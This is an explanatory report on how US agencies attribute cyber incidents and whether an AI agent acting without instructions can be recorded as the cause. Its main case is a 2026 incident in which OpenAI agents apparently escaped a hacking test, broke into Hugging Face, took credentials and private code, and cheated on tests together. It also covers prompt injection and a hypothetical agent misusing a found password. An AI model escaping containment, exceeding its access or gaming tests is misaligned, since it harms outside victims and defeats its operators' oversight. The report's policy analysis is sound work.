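# Which US agencies attribute cyber incidents, and whether any treats an AI system as a possible culprit

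## What attribution is and the three parts an AI system can play

In computer security, attribution means judging who or what caused an incident, and on whose behalf. Prosecutors need it to charge anyone, and governments need it to impose sanctions over a break-in. In the United States, several federal agencies share the work. For most of its history, they could assume that the culprit was a person or an organisation, such as a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge. What to record when there is no such culprit became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

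Federal usage starts from the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). It defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network, or conducted through one, that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. Such an event has altered, exposed or disabled a system, or is about to. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited may also count. A significant cyber incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

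Both definitions are based on harm, and neither requires a culprit, let alone a malicious one. The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's networks. The directive includes "providing attribution" among investigators' tasks but does not define it.

### Which machine, who ran it, who answers for it

Attribution can mean identifying the machine an attack came from, the person who operated it, or whoever was responsible for the attack, and people who disagree about an attribution are often answering different questions. Suppose a water company finds that somebody copied its customer records overnight, and its logs show that the copying came from a rented server in Ohio. This identifies the machine but little else, since attackers routinely work through machines that belong to other people. Investigators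 then obtain the rental records, match the login times and the style of the commands to earlier break-ins, and conclude that a particular man in another country was operating the server. They still have to find out whether he worked for himself, for a gang, or for a ministry that paid him, and the evidence for that (payments, messages, an informant) is seldom on the victim's network. A government can be certain about the server, fairly confident about the man, and guessing about the ministry.

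An AI agent disrupts this sequence at the keyboard step. It is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running commands, to pursue a goal it was given. A plain chatbot returns text and waits, but in an agent, the language model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for thousands of rounds, until the agent reaches the goal or somebody stops it.

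The official version of that description appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary recommendations for companies that train and test such systems. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards. The NSA, the National Security Agency, is an intelligence agency that also works on computer security. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps government bodies and private companies defend their networks. By the agencies' definition, an agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, and a single system may contain several sub-agents. The agencies often use the word "operator", but their list of definitions doesn't include it. Here it means the organisation or person running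 an AI agent.

If an AI agent had broken into the water company, the server in Ohio would play the same role. But the commands would come from a model, which may run in another data centre, under software that a third company wrote. Asking who was operating the machine would still identify the operator, but that can mislead. The operator started the agent, but may not have ordered the break-in or known about it until the water company called.

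### Target, tool or source

An AI system can play one of three parts in an incident. The simplest is the target. For example, a rival firm might break into a laboratory's servers and copy its AI model. Investigators would treat this like any other data theft.

An AI system can also be a person's tool. For example, a fraudster might tell an agent to find hospitals with badly maintained servers and copy their patient files. The agent picks the hospitals and the methods, but the aim and the crime are the fraudster's. Such cases are now common. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that "malicious cyber actors" had been running "SI-enabled campaigns" since at least October against targets including government and law enforcement, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. ("SI" is the federal government's new abbreviation for AI.) The FBI's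 wording treats AI as something the actors used and assumes that someone was behind the campaigns. But the FBI named no individual or group and announced no arrests, so it had not publicly attributed the campaigns to anyone in particular.

As an example of attacks that need little human involvement, Skinner adds that the FBI had issued an advisory a month earlier about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that various attackers had used since at least August. But the degree of human involvement does not decide which part the AI system plays. A person can direct an agent to attack a list of victims and still be responsible for everything it does unsupervised.

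The remaining possibility is an uninstructed action, which is an act by an AI agent that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. Suppose a software firm tells an agent to make a payroll program pass its tests, but the tests need data that the agent does not have. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to a supplier's server, and copies the supplier's staff records. Neither the firm nor an outsider told it to do this. NIST, NSA and CISA use "uninstructed" in the same sense in their definition of a "control incident". The payroll example is plausible by their account, since they advise companies to design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

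It is sometimes hard to tell whether an AI system is the tool or the source. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, and an agent reads the page while doing its job and follows the instruction. This is called prompt injection. The operator didn't order the act, but NIST, NSA and CISA count it as instructed because an adversary supplied the instruction. They treat a model's behaviour the same way if someone deliberately planted it. This seems right, since both cases have a human culprit to look for. But no one can confidently call an act uninstructed without first ruling out a hidden instruction, and the operator holds most of the evidence needed to do that (the agent's orders, everything it read and its training history). The operator also has a stake in the answer, because it is a victim if an outsider planted an instruction, whereas its own controls failed if no one did.

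Goals raise a different difficulty. The payroll firm gave its agent a goal but did not direct it to log in to the supplier's server. The three agencies' definition is based on the action rather than the goal. It more or less has to be, because every agent works towards a goal that somebody gave it, and a rule based only on goals would treat every act as instructed. The definition leaves it to judgement when a loosely worded goal ("get the data, whatever it takes") amounts to direction.

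### The test, and what passing it would mean

Agencies work from mandates, severity scales, lists of possible culprits, playbooks and statutes. For each of these, we can ask whether an official could use it to record an AI system's uninstructed action as the source of an incident, and whether it specifies who decides that this is what happened.

PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident shows why the first half needs careful wording. The payroll case fits the definition because the agent compromised the confidentiality of the supplier's records, which is all the definition requires. An official could therefore record the event, but recording its source would be harder. If the only choices on a form were foreign state, criminal, insider and accident, she might tick "insider", which would send investigators looking for an employee, or "accident", which would suggest a failed disk and might well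 end the inquiry. Neither choice would record that a piece of software found a password and used it.

Adding a fifth category would fix that only if someone is responsible for deciding when it applies. If a text supplies the category but doesn't say who decides, whoever describes the incident first will make the choice, and that will often be the operator.

A document may pass the test by treating an AI system as the source of an incident without treating it as a culprit. Calling a system the source is a claim about causes, and officials have always been able to name causes that nobody could put on trial, such as storms and faulty valves. Calling it a culprit also implies that it intended the harm or that the law can hold it responsible. The definitions from NIST, NSA and CISA describe an AI system as the "source" of a control incident and allow that an agent can "cause" a cybersecurity incident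 at another organisation, but they don't require intent or guilt. An official could apply them without taking a view on whether the payroll agent has intentions.

Naming the agent as the cause also does not excuse anyone else. If a dog bites the postman, the owner may still have to pay. In the payroll case, one could know every command the agent ran and still argue about whether the fault lies with the firm that gave it too much access, the company that trained the model, or the supplier whose password was left in a file. There is a serious worry that a box for uninstructed actions gives every careless operator an excuse, but recording the cause need not settle who is responsible if the two are separate entries. Without the box, the record shows either a human attacker who does not exist or a mishap that calls for no explanation.

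### Why federal documents say "super intelligence"

The October 2026 guidance uses the term "SI agents" instead of "AI agents" in its own definitions. A reader who knows the older meaning of superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human, could easily think the document is about the distant future. The term comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The White House's stated reason, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

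"Super intelligence" (SI) covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order borrows its definition of SI from the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual surroundings "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Even a modest program can therefore be an SI system. The definition also leaves room for uninstructed actions, because a human can define the objective without defining the act, as in the payroll case. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, likewise notes that the change marks no new technological milestone.

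*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Only Congress can put that definition into law. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu of California has said Congress will reserve the term for models at or near the level it used to suggest.

Several offices that matter to the handling of AI incidents have changed their names:

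- NIST's centre for testing AI systems is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had already changed its name once. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, well before the order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
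- The NSA signed the October guidance through its Super Intelligence Security Center, almost certainly the body it had previously run as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center.
- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

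The administration has also created a new Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

Usage remains mixed. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that an internal cable extended the change to the department's emails, speeches and official titles. Yet Giella found a page on the department's website that introduces a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. Wiley Rein points out that existing federal statutes and regulations also keep it, as do documents that federal agencies issued before the change. Anyone searching federal records for incidents that an AI system caused has to search under both names.

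## Which agencies investigate, advise and name the culprit

No federal agency decides alone who was behind a cyber attack. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA and the intelligence agencies supply evidence and analysis, and the White House strongly influences what the government tells the public. This division of labour comes from PPD-41, the 2016 directive that defines a cyber incident by the harm it does.

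The directive splits the response into three "lines of effort", which agencies carry out at the same time. All three apply to any cyber incident, but each has a lead agency only when the incident is significant.

| Line of effort | Lead agency | What the work includes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Department of Justice, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, "providing attribution", linking related incidents, finding ways to disrupt the attacker |
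| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through a centre that now belongs to CISA | Helping the victim protect its systems, limiting the damage, finding others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC) | Sharing intelligence, analysing trends, spotting gaps in what the government knows, helping to weaken adversaries |

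The words "providing attribution" appear once in the directive, in its description of threat response, just after "collecting evidence and gathering intelligence". The Obama administration did not specify what investigators should attribute, how sure they must be or whom they should tell. An FBI agent could arguably provide attribution by briefing a prosecutor, the National Security Council or the victim. Attribution does not appear in the descriptions of the other two lines of effort, or in the list of tasks that the FBI and CISA may share, such as talking to the victim. The job therefore falls to the FBI, although nearly everyone else involved holds some of the evidence.

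Under the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive*, which accompanies PPD-41, the Secretary of Defense manages both threat response and asset response on military networks, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same on the intelligence agencies' networks. Responsibility for responding to a single series of attacks can therefore be split between agencies. In November 2026, according to YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026), hackers reached systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department within eight days. Under the annex, the FBI, itself one of the victims, would investigate the Agriculture breach, and CISA would help the department recover. If the CIA system belongs to the intelligence agencies' shared network, the Director of National Intelligence would manage that response.

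### How the agencies coordinate

For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary committee that normally consists of the three lead agencies and any department that oversees the affected industry. If the victim were a water company, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency would join. Committees of the National Security Council can order the agencies to form a group, as can any two agencies that regularly deal with cyber incidents at the White House. The agencies must form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The group may also bring in private companies, which could include the operator of an AI agent.

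Each agency in the group keeps control of its own staff and legal powers, so the group cannot make the NSA hand over an intercept or the FBI change its conclusion. After the group dissolves, a White House official orders a report, due within 30 days, on how well the group handled the incident. The White House annex does not require that report to explain what caused the incident.

The Cyber Response Group, a standing White House body, settles disputes that the agencies cannot. Its members include senior officials from State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The group also weighs options for responding and considers "the policy implications for public messaging". At this stage, attribution can become a political decision as well as a finding. Diplomats may want to avoid accusing a government during a negotiation, prosecutors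 may want to keep an indictment secret until they can arrest someone, and an intelligence agency may fear exposing an informant.

Neither the directive nor its annex explains how officials should choose between competing attributions. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns the directive into working arrangements. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision, lists eight key decisions and who makes each of them. For instance, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide by consensus how severe an incident is, and the National Security Council decides if they can't agree. None of the eight decisions is about who caused the incident. Finding the "perpetrating threat actors" (whoever carried out the attack) appears in a separate table of joint activities, with Justice and the FBI listed first among the participants. The agencies are supposed to work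 on this together, but the plan doesn't make anyone responsible for declaring who did it.

The draft probably never became policy. CISA expected to publish the final plan by the end of 2024, according to its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), but that December it released only a draft, and it took comments until 14 February 2025. In August 2025, CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still offered only the draft and the original 2016 plan. CISA does not appear to have published a final version since, which leaves the 2016 plan in place.

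In 2016, the annex gave Homeland Security and Justice 180 days to write a "concept of operations" describing how a coordination group would work. Eight years later, the CISA draft still listed a concept of operations for the group as a task to be done.

### The FBI

The FBI's authority to investigate federal crimes comes from general law-enforcement statutes. PPD-41 added the lead role in significant cyber incidents, on the grounds that a foreign state could often be behind them or they could affect national security in another way. Because the FBI handles both law enforcement and counterintelligence, it can keep a case if an apparent thief turns out to work for a foreign government.

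The National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force brings together investigators from the FBI and other agencies to compare leads. The Secret Service also investigates some computer crimes, mainly financial ones.

The FBI's most useful contribution to attribution is its access to evidence through legal compulsion. Prosecutors and courts can require a hosting company to hand over rental records, or a bank to hand over an account history. They could also require the software firm behind the payroll agent that logged in to a supplier's server to produce the agent's instructions and logs. Without those, investigators would have to rely on what the firm chose to tell them. But investigators generally need to suspect a crime before they can use these powers, and it's not obvious who committed one if nobody told the agent to break in.

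According to the CISA draft, the FBI "investigates, attributes, and disrupts malicious cyber activity". This is clearer than PPD-41's "providing attribution", but narrower, because "malicious" implies someone with bad intentions, and the payroll agent may have had none.

### CISA

CISA's teams search networks for intruders and help victims recover, usually on request. The agency can also order civilian federal agencies to fix urgent weaknesses. PPD-41 put the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center in charge of asset response, and federal law now places that centre inside CISA. The statute makes the centre a civilian point of contact for sharing information about cyber threats and incidents.

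It has no formal role in naming a culprit, but its staff may be among the first outsiders to examine the evidence, and they are supposed to pass what they learn to the FBI. Restoring systems can conflict with preserving evidence. A hospital with no working computers wants them back as soon as possible, but wiping a server to get it running can destroy the logs that show who was on it. PPD-41 tells agencies to balance recovery against investigation and leaves the details to them.

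YAC News reported that by November 2026 CISA had lost a third of its staff and still had no confirmed director. At the same time, the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with the Pentagon's chief information officer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). CISA's standing on AI also looks uncertain. Geller found no sign of the agency in the government's latest AI security project (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), although it did sign the October guidance on control incidents.

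There is little public evidence about how the staff losses have affected attribution. Any harm is probably indirect. With fewer people to send, CISA would reach some victims later, when the evidence might be gone, or not at all. But large companies often hire private investigators, and the FBI can collect evidence itself. The effect would probably be worst for victims that can't afford private help, such as small towns and rural hospitals.

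### CTIIC and the cuts at the intelligence director's office

CTIIC combines what the intelligence agencies know and looks for what is missing. One agency may have intercepted a message, another may have an informant, and the FBI may have a seized server, but each alone might not be enough to identify the culprit. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* describes four offices within CTIIC, one of which manages cyber intelligence across the agencies. ODNI is also supposed to get secret reports declassified, or rewritten at a lower classification, so that people outside the intelligence agencies can use them.

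In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to shrink ODNI by nearly half. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called CTIIC redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments, already monitored cyber threats. The plan moved the centre's core functions to the council and to ODNI's Mission Integration office. Gabbard's staff estimated that this would save $10 million a year, out of more than $700 million for the whole plan.

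Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that CTIIC was critical for sharing cyber information across the US government and with other governments. The Cipher Brief published an argument that closing it could bring back the disjointed intelligence work that preceded the September 2001 attacks. Gabbard's case for closing it is stronger on analysis than on coordination. The council might well be able to write the assessments that CTIIC wrote, but PPD-41 also gave CTIIC a job during live incidents, when someone has to get answers from several agencies within hours. On coordination, the fact sheet says only that "numerous entities" in the executive branch coordinate cyber issues, without naming any.

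It's unclear whether CTIIC still exists, because the fact sheet's term "descoping" could mean a smaller centre or none. In July 2026 ODNI's undated web page *CTIIC* still described the centre as the lead agency for intelligence support in significant incidents. This is weak evidence that the centre still exists, since government web pages often stay up after the offices they describe have closed. The same text appears in ODNI's *Who We Are*, under a notice that the site is an archive and no longer updated. ODNI does not seem to have announced who holds the lead role now, though PPD-41 still assigns it to CTIIC.

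Further cuts followed in June 2026. The acting director, Bill Pulte, put a senior official on leave, and intelligence officers on loan to ODNI were believed to have returned to their own agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). CTIIC depends on such officers because it draws its staff from across the intelligence agencies. A month later, Pulte announced a 30% reduction in ODNI's staff and said that a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals was under way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). He did not disclose how many people that round affected, and the number of departing staff who had worked on cyber threats is not public either. But the intelligence part of the system has fewer people than it had in 2016, and its lead may exist only formally.

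### The NSA

The NSA may hold the most revealing evidence in a case against a foreign state, although PPD-41 does not make it a lead agency. It collects foreign signals intelligence under Executive Order 12333 (1981). If an officer in a foreign ministry orders a break-in by phone or email, the NSA may intercept the order, and that evidence can show whom the attacker was working for.

The NSA is less well placed to recognise when an AI agent has acted without instructions. There would be no order to intercept, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that nobody gave it, since the NSA may have missed it. The NSA's focus on foreign intelligence would also be a poor fit if both the agent and its operator were American. In the payroll case, the relevant instructions are on the software firm's own servers.

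The NSA is also responsible for protecting national security systems, the computers that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (June 2026) makes the NSA's director the National Manager for these systems. It replaces a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum but does not change PPD-41. The director recommends how to respond to incidents that affect these systems across the government, and had 60 days to propose new rules on which incidents agencies must report.

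The director can also order an agency to take protective action in an emergency. One ground is intelligence that an adversary is able and willing to attack. Another is a sufficiently serious "known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk", which doesn't have to involve an adversary. If an AI agent began copying files between classified networks, the director could order an agency to shut it out without first determining whether anyone had sent it. The memorandum does not make the director responsible for determining that afterwards.

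### Who announces the culprit

Under PPD-41, federal responders should generally leave it to victims to inform the public. If the government has a significant interest in making a statement, responders should coordinate it with the victim where possible. For a significant incident, the coordination group tries to keep the agencies' statements consistent, and the Cyber Response Group can set a communications strategy.

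The White House tends to make the formal announcement when the government wants to accuse another state publicly. The Justice Department names culprits in indictments, the Treasury in sanctions notices, and the State Department in diplomatic protests. An indictment needs a defendant, sanctions need a person or organisation whose property the Treasury can freeze, and a protest needs a government to receive it. An AI system is none of these, so an announcement about an action it took without instructions would have to come from the White House or one of the investigating agencies, unless prosecutors decided to charge the operator.

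At the end of 2026, much of this work could pass through one man. Jay Clayton already runs ODNI and the Super Intelligence Task Force, and he was also due to lead the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies as national cyber director, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office in interim capacity*. That might speed up decisions about an incident that an AI system caused, but the arrangement came about by chance and ends when Davies takes over.

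### An example: SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds case, the system worked roughly as its designers intended. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells network-management software called Orion. Intruders hid malicious code in Orion updates, which customers installed believing they were routine. On 16 December 2020 the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced that they had formed a coordination group under PPD-41, in a statement reproduced in *Document* (Marañon, 2020).

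Three weeks later, on 5 January 2021, FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021) gave the agencies' first attribution, holding an "Advanced Persistent Threat (APT) actor, likely Russian in origin" responsible for most or all of the recently discovered break-ins. According to Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement*, about 18,000 customers had received the tainted software, but the intruders had gone further into far fewer networks, including those of fewer than ten federal agencies.

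In the January statement, the agencies named a country but not an organisation, and they qualified the attribution with "likely". Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, had already publicly blamed Russia, and some outside experts had already suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The White House formally named the SVR on 15 April 2021, a hundred days after the joint statement, and said the intelligence agencies had high confidence in the judgement. On the same day the Treasury imposed sanctions on Russian technology companies, and the administration expelled ten Russian diplomats. Investigators may have needed some of the hundred days to strengthen the evidence, but a new president had also taken office in January, and his officials had to decide how to respond. An outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the delay.

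Security analysts use the term "advanced persistent threat" for skilled, well-funded groups that stay inside a network for months. Skill and patience used to be reasonable evidence that a state was involved, because few others could fund such work. They are weaker evidence now that an AI agent can try thousands of commands without tiring. Investigators who found a patient and capable intruder today would need to ask whether it was a group at all, and the January 2021 wording doesn't allow for the possibility that it wasn't.

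### Whether these mandates cover an AI system

The directive and the documents that build on it mix neutral language with language about enemies. "Providing attribution" and the whole description of asset response would fit any kind of cause, but intelligence support includes the ability to "degrade or mitigate adversary threat capabilities". In the CISA draft, the purpose of attribution is to "hold the perpetrators accountable". The wording evidently reflects a concern with spies and criminals, but nothing in the documents is conditional on a human culprit. The FBI leads threat response in every significant incident outside military and intelligence networks, whether or not a foreign state turns out to be involved.

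There is a good case that the existing rules already cover AI systems, without any change to PPD-41. Suppose an American company's agent disabled the patient records of forty hospitals without being told to. This would be a significant incident because of the danger to public health. The FBI would lead the investigation, CISA would help the hospitals, and the Department of Health and Human Services would join the coordination group. The group could invite the company that ran the agent and the NIST centre that tests AI models. The Secretary of Homeland Security might also be able to release emergency money, which CISA says depends on the incident being significant and other resources being short. The FBI could then "provide attribution" by reporting that the agent acted without instructions.

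The best argument for keeping the current rules is that investigators don't know at the start who or what caused an incident. The hospital agent might have been following an instruction that a foreign intelligence service hid on a web page. Ruling that out takes subpoenas, forensic work and intelligence about foreign services, which the existing agencies can supply. If the rules sent AI incidents to a separate body from the first day, officials would have to guess the cause before investigating, and a foreign service could benefit from a wrong guess.

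The rules may fall short once the FBI has ruled out a human attacker. There would be nobody to arrest or sanction, unless the operator had broken the law, but it would still be urgent to find out why the agent did it, whether other companies are running the same model in the same way, and whether the operator's account is true. The FBI would still have some duties, such as identifying other victims and dealing with any immediate threat. But PPD-41 makes nobody responsible for explaining an AI system's behaviour, and it gives NIST, which tests such systems, no part in investigating incidents. The CISA draft mentions one body that might have taken this on, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts who studied major incidents and recommended improvements. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

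The payroll case would almost certainly not count as significant, so it would have no lead agency. But PPD-41 allows a group of related incidents to count as significant together, and an AI model makes such groups more likely because thousands of companies may run the same one. If two hundred firms each found that an agent had used someone else's password and copied some files, the total harm could be serious. The FBI, which is responsible for threat response, would first have to notice that the incidents were related. It can only link incidents it hears about, and each firm might have recorded its own as an employee's mistake.

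The rule about deferring to victims could also let an AI agent's operator strongly influence how everyone else first hears about an incident the agent caused. An agent that breaks out of its operator's network may damage that network on the way, which makes the operator a victim as well as the party whose controls failed. PPD-41 directs responders to let victims take the lead in informing the public and doesn't provide for a victim in this position.

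On balance, the mandates are adequate for starting an investigation but not for finishing one. Nothing in PPD-41 would stop an FBI official from recording an AI system as the source of an incident. But no document makes anyone responsible for concluding that there was no human culprit, or requires another agency to accept that conclusion. The unfinished response plan would be an obvious place to fix this. It already has a procedure for settling disagreements about an incident's severity, and CISA could add one for disagreements about its cause.

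## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 and whom the agencies named

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible and announced it. No US agency appears to have published its own finding. In the smaller cases that came to light afterwards, AI companies, a British government institute or outside researchers traced the agents. Federal agencies' public warnings about AI in cyber attacks have mostly been about attacks that people ran with AI tools.

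### What the victim could tell

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents left their test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI wrote in a technical report on 26 August that the agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and a limited amount of internal data, and had downloaded four private collections of code.

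Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the break-in public on 16 July. It described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". By then the company had shut the intruder out and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know whose system it was. Its evidence included a log of more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived machines, and the system's resemblance to software that security researchers use to run agents. Hugging Face used AI to work through the log and said this took hours rather than the usual days.

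Hugging Face had therefore worked out correctly, within days, that software was choosing the commands. It could not tell which model was involved, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. Both suggestions assume that a person was using the model as a tool. So does the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards on commercial models blocked its own forensic work. The assumption was reasonable given the evidence the company had.

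Many of the outside experts consulted for Bailey (2026), *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, made the same assumption and went further, taking the intruder for a foreign government probing defences. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, came closer to the truth, writing that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). But he wrote this after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and the July notice contains no such suspicion. Even if the company did suspect a laboratory, that does not mean it suspected the attack had happened without anyone there ordering it.

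Hugging Face's investigation found one strong clue, the network name of an OpenAI server, and the company told OpenAI about it on 20 July. When Hugging Face noticed the name and how it interpreted it are not public. Even if it had interpreted the name promptly and correctly, it would have identified only a machine, not whether an employee, an intruder or nobody at all had sent the agents. An investigator might well have concluded that somebody had first broken into OpenAI.

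### Who identified the source, and when

OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July, using information from Hugging Face. The most detailed evidence is OpenAI's technical report. On 17 July, the day after the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its own research systems. Staff linked the activity to a hacking test but not to Hugging Face.

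The next day OpenAI's staff examined files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because it had seen its attacker take them. It had also found the storage account and the OpenAI server. Both companies had been investigating the same incident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened.

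OpenAI has an interest in how this story is told, but there are good reasons to accept its dates. A company inventing a flattering account would probably have left out the query of 17 July, in which OpenAI asked the victim of its agents whether it had been harmed. The date of 20 July also fits an earlier Reuters report, *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which relied on Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. Reuters reported that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July. That leaves out the customer query of 17 July, perhaps because Wolf didn't know about it or didn't think it counted.

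Several other versions are still in circulation. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company to disclose it. OpenAI's statement that day encouraged this reading by saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered trouble on OpenAI's own network and needed Hugging Face's reply to connect it to the attack. According to the August account, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out, although the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* could suggest that it knew and kept quiet.

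The claim that the FBI alerted OpenAI seems to come from a change of wording. Reuters, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch. Paganini (2026), summarising that story on the website Security Affairs, wrote that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement". That order of events is probably right, but the phrase reads as though the FBI had tipped OpenAI off, which neither Reuters nor OpenAI reported.

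The claim that OpenAI learned from the victim's notice is closer to the truth. Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after 16 July. The notice prompted OpenAI's customer query and would have helped staff see what the credentials meant. But the alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own systems, and the credentials would have led its staff to Hugging Face even without the notice.

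OpenAI could have found out sooner that its agents were responsible. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led its responders to agents behaving unexpectedly in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July responders found a compromised internal service and shut it down, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". For a week after the break-in ended, the victim knew more about the attack than OpenAI did.

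### Seven hundred agents, or one model, or one company

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models", including the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It said the models had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to a hacking test. Delangue accepted this and wrote that his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

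Hugging Face's agreement is some evidence for OpenAI's account, because the victim could compare that account with its own logs. But those logs cover what the agents did at Hugging Face, and only OpenAI's records could show what instructions the agents had received. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

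Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's records in August and published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood, called the attack "an offshoot" of a larger effort in which the agents helped one another cheat on the tests. Until then, most people had pictured one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

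It is unclear what to count as a single culprit here, a problem that seldom arises with human attackers. The 700 agents were separate runs of a small number of models, and OpenAI said that one unreleased research model had driven most of the intrusion. An official recording the culprit could defensibly enter 700 agents, two models or one company.

The best choice depends on what the record is for. Someone trying to prevent a repeat needs to know which model was involved, because every new run of it may behave the same way, and OpenAI did stop all use of the research model on 25 July. A prosecutor or an insurer would be more interested in the company. The number of agents helps describe the scale of the attack but would be a poor measure of the number of culprits.

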